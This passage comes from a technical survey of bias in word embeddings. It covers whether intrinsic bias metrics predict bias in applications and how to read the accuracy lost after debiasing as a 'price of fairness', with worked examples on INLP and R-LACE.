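Such failures raise a wider doubt about measuring bias in the vectors at all. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made versions of word2vec and fastText embeddings that were less or more biased than usual, trained applications on each, and compared WEAT scores with the applications' performance gaps between groups. They changed the bias either by deleting some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors of chosen words closer together or further apart.

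The study found no consistent relationship between WEAT scores and the performance gap between groups across hundreds of trained models. In English coreference resolution, which means working out who a pronoun refers to, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gap for word2vec but none for fastText. In English hate-speech detection, the correlation with the gap in recall was positive for one way of changing the bias and negative for the other, so the two cancelled out. In Spanish, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed an overall positive correlation. The study did not test projection methods such as hard debiasing, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that they hardly change a word's neighbours.

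Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the earlier study had compared different biases. Its WEAT lists concerned subjects such as mathematics and art, while the coreference test used occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao took new word lists from each application's test data and built 45 embeddings with varying amounts of bias. For coreference, the correlation between WEAT and the performance gap was 0.83 to 0.91 with the new lists, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 with the old ones. For hate speech, the correlation was only −0.23 to 0.33, even with matched lists.

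The coreference result is strong evidence that matching matters. However, it came from a wide range of embeddings, including some deliberately made more biased, so a small improvement in WEAT may not make an application noticeably fairer. Katô and Miyao also warn that an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. Some of that gap may come from the coreference system's training text, which debiasing the embedding does not change.

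Dawkins compared five other measures, including clustering and recoverability, with errors on the sentences about a person and found correlations between 0.09 and 0.43. With only 16 embeddings, even 0.43 could be due to chance, but a moderate relationship is also possible.

Later work on language models is just as divided. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found the same matching problem with a measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application: it explained only 2.5% of the variation when computed on a different dataset from the application's. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measures for a model and for the tasks it performs from prompts, and found that bias can carry over from the model to those tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work and cites weak correlations for models that had further training on a task, and stronger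 ones for prompting and summarisation. But *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that measured associations are an unreliable guide to biased decisions. Together, these results show that a better bias score is weak evidence of a fairer application unless the two concern the same words and the same harm. They do not establish that debiasing a static embedding is useless.

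### The case for partial removal

Each of these methods does remove what it defines as bias. Even Gonen and Goldberg call hard debiasing a perfect solution for removing the gender direction from neutral words. Sometimes that is the bias that matters, as in the imagined search for computer science students, where the ranking depends on how close computing terms are to "John" and "Mary". If those names are an equalized pair, the two pages will rank equally, whatever the other neighbours of "programmer" are. This isn't guaranteed for names outside the list of equalized pairs.

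Ravfogel and colleagues likewise claim only that their method removes linear information, and they say users must check for themselves whether the result is fair. The method still removed most of the occupational stereotyping in Dawkins's test.

Weakening gender directions can work better than removing them completely. Dawkins took the four main directions of difference between female and male first names and weakened each in proportion to how much of the variation it explained. In GN-GloVe without its gender dimension, this reduced the error on sentences with words like "man" and "woman" from 0.149 to 0.111, while the SimLex-999 score stayed at about 0.375. Removing the same four directions completely left the error at 0.150. The result needs confirmation on another task, because Dawkins chose the number of directions by how well the resulting bias measure correlated with errors on this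 task.

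## Reading the loss as a price of fairness

The term "price of fairness" has a technical meaning, and most drops in benchmark scores after debiasing word embeddings measure something slightly different.

### Where the phrase comes from

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011 for problems in which a planner divides resources among several parties. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) restates their definition. The utilitarian solution makes the sum of everyone's utility as large as possible, while the fair solution follows some rule about sharing. The price is the relative difference between the two totals:

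price of fairness = (utilitarian total − fair total) / utilitarian total

Suppose an hour on a shared computer is worth 10 units to one laboratory and 5 to another. The utilitarian solution gives the first laboratory the whole hour, for a total of 10. A rule that makes the worse-off party as well off as possible gives the first laboratory 20 minutes and the second 40, so each gets 3.33 units. The total falls to 6.67, a loss of one third, which is the price of fairness.

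In machine learning, a model's prediction error takes the place of total utility, and a limit on unfairness takes the place of the sharing rule. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, set the limit as a share α of the unfairness of the best unrestricted model:

PoF(α) = lowest error with unfairness at most α times the original / lowest error with no limit

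A value of 1 means that fairness adds no error. Berk and colleagues computed the price of fairness on six datasets and found no common pattern. Stricter fairness limits raised the error only mildly for predictions of reoffending (the COMPAS dataset) and prison sentence length, but steadily for predictions of local crime rates and bar exam results.

Other papers define the price of fairness a little differently. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) subtracts one error rate from the other instead of dividing, and *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) does much the same. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) returns to the relative loss of utility but takes the worst case over all possible problems, where the loss can come arbitrarily close to total. The choice of definition affects how large a loss looks. If the error rate rises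 from 20% to 22%, the price is 2 percentage points as a difference, 1.10 as a ratio, and 2.5% as a share of the original accuracy.

### One method's loss and the best possible loss

All these definitions compare the best unrestricted system with the best fair one, whereas a debiasing experiment compares one system before and after one method. Suppose the best unrestricted classifier scores 85% and the best one that meets some fairness limit scores 83%, so the price of fairness is 2 points. If a debiasing method meets the limit but lowers the first classifier's score to 78%, the loss is 7 points, 5 of which a better method could have avoided. The measured loss is therefore only an upper bound on the price of fairness.

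Even that holds only if the starting system was the best available. If a mediocre classifier goes from 80% to 79.5%, the measured loss of 0.5 points is smaller than the true price of 2. The experiment does show that users of that classifier need not give up more than half a point. For the same reason, a score that rises after debiasing does not mean that the price of fairness is negative. Occupation accuracy, for example, rose when Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to bags of words. A limit on unfairness only shrinks the set of systems to choose from, so it cannot raise the best achievable score, but a system that was not the best can easily improve when it is debiased.

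In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) studied property tax assessment using 26 million home sales in the United States, where assessors tend to overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones. When they added information about each property to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Many assessors work with sparse data, which pulls their estimates towards the local average, so better data improves both accuracy and fairness. A trade-off could still appear once the models were good enough. The fairness measure also makes agreement between the two more likely than many other measures would, because an assessor who valued every home correctly would be perfectly fair by definition.

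Working out how much of a loss is avoidable requires an estimate of the best possible result. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) provides one for problems with two classes and two groups. The method needs only each case's group and its soft label, the probability that the right answer is yes. The best classifier with no fairness limit answers yes whenever that probability is at least 0.5, while a fairness limit gives each group a different cut-off. For example, if the groups are equally large and both must get yes equally often, the cut-offs might be 0.55 and 0.45.

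A projection may add more errors than necessary because it alters every vector without regard to which answers will change. Moving a cut-off changes the closest calls first, and these add the fewest expected errors. If "yes" has a 0.52 probability of being correct for someone, changing their answer to "no" adds only 0.04 expected errors. If the probability is 0.90, the same change adds 0.80.

On synthetic and real data, Sharma and colleagues' estimated optimum had a lower error at a given level of unfairness than nearly all the methods they compared. They attribute the exception to an algorithm that optimises a different bound. Their comparison did not include debiased embeddings, and the theory would have to be extended to cover 28 occupations. Someone who publishes word vectors may also be unable to achieve the optimum, because separate cut-offs require the program to know each person's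 group. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair* that this is often infeasible.

Whether fairness requires a loss of utility can matter in court. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, note that American employment law may allow an employer to use a variable that stands in for a protected attribute if no less discriminatory practice achieves the same utility. They add that some rulings of the European Court of Justice have accepted a loss of accuracy as a justification. A large loss from one debiasing method would be weak support for such a defence if another method achieves nearly the same fairness with a smaller loss.

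### An exchange rate from the biography experiment

The 2022 biography experiment is one such case. Dividing the accuracy lost by the reduction in the true-positive-rate gap measures the trade-off. The table gives this ratio for frozen BERT vectors, which started at 79.14% accuracy with a gap of 0.145.

| Method | Accuracy lost, points | Reduction in gap | Points lost per 0.01 of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
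| INLP, 1 direction | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 0.28 | 0.036 | 0.08 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 1.86 | 0.043 | 0.43 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 7.20 | 0.046 | 1.57 |

Removing 100 directions with INLP reduced utility about twenty times as much per unit of gap closed as removing one with R-LACE. Both hid gender from linear classifiers about equally well, so for someone who wants that result, the twentyfold difference comes from the choice of method. When both methods removed 100 directions, the difference was less than fourfold.

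An average rate also hides how much greater the loss is for the last part of a reduction. Going from R-LACE with one direction to INLP's gap of 0.099 would lose another 6.92 points for a further reduction of 0.010, or 6.9 points per 0.01. The method with the lowest rate in the table isn't necessarily the best choice either, since INLP with one direction closed little of the gap and left gender 99% predictable.

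The rates also depend on how fairness is measured. Ravfogel and colleagues report the correlation, across occupations, between the gap and the share of women. It fell from 0.813 to 0.680 with one R-LACE direction and to 0.604 with 100 INLP directions, so INLP's loss per unit of improvement was about sixteen times as large. A single INLP direction made the correlation slightly worse, at 0.816, so its rate has no useful meaning.

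The table gives no error bars for frozen BERT. For fine-tuned BERT, the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.01 over five runs. Even if an error of 0.01 in each of the table's reductions had exaggerated the difference between the two methods, INLP's rate would still be about twelve times R-LACE's. On the fine-tuned model, R-LACE with one direction changed accuracy by 0.03 points and the gap by 0.006. Both changes are within the spread between runs, so a rate computed from them would be mostly noise.

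### Three parts of a loss

Accuracy can drop after debiasing for three reasons, and only the first could be attributed to fairness itself. First, the classifier may have used the protected attribute as a proxy for the answer and can no longer do so. Second, debiasing may have damaged meaning unrelated to the attribute. Third, the choice of test examples and the randomness of training add noise.

A linear example adapted from Plečko and Bareinboim separates the first two parts. Let X be a protected attribute that is 0 or 1 equally often, and let W be a feature equal to X + e, where e is independent of X and has variance 1. The outcome to predict is W plus random error. A predictor that always guesses the average outcome has a mean squared error 1.25 higher than the best predictor's. Of this, 0.25 comes from giving up X (its variance) and 1.00 from giving up e. A predictor that uses W − X keeps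 e and loses only the 0.25, and its average prediction is still the same for both groups. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's stricter criterion, X may not influence the prediction along any single causal path, even if the influences cancel out, so this second predictor would fail.

With real vectors, researchers could separate the parts of the loss by comparing the original and altered vectors under several conditions. In the next table, "balanced" data contain every combination of attribute and answer equally often, so the attribute does not help predict the answer.

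| Comparison | Sources of the loss |
|---|---|
| Original and debiased vectors, classifiers trained and tested on natural data | Proxy, collateral damage, noise |
| The same two sets of vectors, classifiers trained and tested on balanced data | Collateral damage, noise |
| Original vectors and vectors without the same number of random directions, balanced data | Damage from removing any directions, noise |
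| Original vectors twice, with different random seeds and test examples | Noise |

If the losses in the first three comparisons are 5, 3 and 1 points, and repeated runs differ by about half a point, then about 2 points came from the proxy and 3 from collateral damage. Of those 3 points, 1 would have occurred regardless of what the removed directions encoded. The debiasing projection must be the same in the first two comparisons, because a projection recomputed on balanced data might remove different directions.

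No debiasing study appears to have run all four comparisons, but published results allow partial answers. In the dialect experiment with the strongest skew, the proxy accounts for a little more than half of INLP's loss, by a rough estimate. On the biographies, R-LACE lost another 1.58 points when it removed 99 more directions than it needed to hide gender from linear classifiers. Because the occupation classifier was also linear, most of that extra loss was probably collateral damage. For the same reason, most of the 7.20 points that INLP lost were probably collateral damage too.

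### Whether the trade-off is real

Bolukbasi and colleagues found almost no loss on similarity tests and recommended leaning towards neutral vectors. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a 2021 study by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani that also found the trade-off negligible in practice. A small loss is a good reason to debias by default, but the benefit is limited to the bias that the method removes, and hard debiasing left most of the stereotyped groupings in place.

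Others hold that a trade-off is unavoidable. The general argument is that a fairness requirement shrinks the set of choices, and Zhao and Gordon's base-rate theorem quantifies the resulting loss when the groups' base rates differ. *The cost of fairness in classification* shows that the best possible loss never falls as the fairness requirement tightens, and that, for the measures it covers, each further step raises the loss by at least as much as the one before. Plečko and Bareinboim computed how much disparity their models removed per unit of added error on several real datasets, and found fairness and utility almost always in tension. They add that studies which find no trade-off often require only equal error rates, which may reduce utility very little where prediction is already good.

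Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, trace the trade-off to data that describe one group less clearly than another. Suppose a test score averages 1 for unqualified people and 4 for qualified people in the first group, but 1 and 3 in the second, always with a standard deviation of 1. If qualified and unqualified people are equally common, the most accurate cut-offs are 2.5 and 2, which miss 6.7% of qualified people in the first group and 15.9% in the second. Lowering the second cut-off to 1.5 makes these rates equal but admits more unqualified people, raising the second group's overall error from 15.9% to 18.8%. A more informative test for the second group would remove the reason for the trade-off. Similarly, if an embedding represents women's biographies less clearly than men's, better vectors might help more than removing gender from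 the existing ones.

Dutta and colleagues also prove that any fair classifier with less than the best accuracy on the given data would be both fair and optimal on some ideal data. They conclude that researchers should measure accuracy against unbiased data. The theorem supports this less than it may seem to, because such ideal data exist whether the real data are biased or the groups really differ.

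The case for treating the trade-off as an artefact is stronger when there is independent reason to think the labels are wrong. Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, with 50 qualified people in each group, and a manager wrongly marks 10 of the qualified women as unqualified. One classifier reproduces the manager's labels, and another correctly identifies all 100 qualified people. Measured against the manager's labels, the first is 100% accurate and the second 95%, so the fairer classifier appears 5 points less accurate. Measured against the truth, the scores are reversed. The true-positive-rate gap doesn't expose the problem if it is calculated from the manager's labels, because it is then zero for both classifiers. Calculated from the truth, the gap for the first classifier is 0.20, because it identifies all the qualified men but only 80% of the qualified women.

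Wick, Panda and Tristan ran this kind of experiment in *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), using simulated data modelled on COMPAS. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against biased labels but more accurate when scored against unbiased ones. The simulation assumed that the true labels were independent of the protected attribute, and Wick and colleagues acknowledge that fairness can reduce accuracy when that assumption is false. They also found that most fairness methods failed when the bias came from how people were selected for the training data. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these results and found that reweighting the training examples corrected for this selection bias but not for biased labels.

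Defrance and colleagues tested the idea on real data about 856 students. They trained classifiers on other people's predictions of how the students would do at school, then scored them against both those predictions and the students' actual results. Accuracy and fairness traded off when measured against the predictions, but tended to improve together when measured against the actual results. This is better evidence than a simulation, but still weak because the sample is small. Even if all 856 students had been in the test set, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

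For debiased embeddings, this argument applies well to similarity tests, where the human ratings may contain the stereotypes that debiasing removes. It applies much less to the biographies, because the label is the occupation that a person's biography states, so calling a surgeon a nurse is a real error. A program trained on past hiring decisions would be much closer to the manager example.

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argue that speaking of the "cost of fairness" makes fairness the side that needs defending, and that one could just as reasonably speak of the "cost of accuracy". The biography figures can be read that way too. Compared with R-LACE's vectors, the original BERT vectors are 0.28 points more accurate, but their gap is 0.036 wider. Few people would choose the original vectors if the comparison were put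 like this, though the figures are the same. Changing the wording doesn't settle cases like INLP's, where the loss is 7.20 points and a real choice remains.

### Who bears the loss, and in what units

An average loss shows little about who bears it. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026), which concerns facial recognition, argues that evaluations should report performance and disparity separately so that the people responsible can weigh them. The same advice applies to the biographies. If an occupation makes up 0.5% of the test set, the classifier could go from recognising 80% of its members to 24%, and overall accuracy would fall by only 0.28 points, which is R-LACE's entire loss. Ravfogel and colleagues don't report accuracy by occupation, so their table doesn't show whether the loss was concentrated in this way.

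The exchange rate also combines two measures that weight people differently. Accuracy counts every biography equally, so large occupations dominate it, while the gap counts every occupation equally. The loss of accuracy and the narrower gap may therefore affect different people. A gap can also narrow because the favoured group does worse. If a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 75% of male ones, debiasing could close the gap by bringing both rates to 75% or both to 88%. Reporting each group's rate before and after debiasing would show which happened.

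Losses on different benchmarks can't be added up. A drop of one percentage point in accuracy means one more wrong answer per hundred texts, but a drop of 0.01 in a Spearman correlation doesn't correspond to any fixed number of wrong answers. Using relative changes doesn't solve the problem, because a rise in correlation from 0.20 to 0.26 and a rise in accuracy from 60% to 78% are both 30%, and there is no reason to think them equally useful. Berk and colleagues had a similar problem with fairness penalties, whose scale differed between datasets, so they divided each penalty by its value for the unrestricted model. This made the curves easier to compare, but they caution that one dataset can then have a higher price of fairness than another even though its absolute unfairness is lower.

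Within a single application, the losses can be counted as errors. Over 100,000 biographies, removing one direction with R-LACE would add about 280 wrong occupations, and removing 100 directions with INLP would add about 7,200. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how the errors affect people, which differs between a program that sorts search results and one that screens job applicants.
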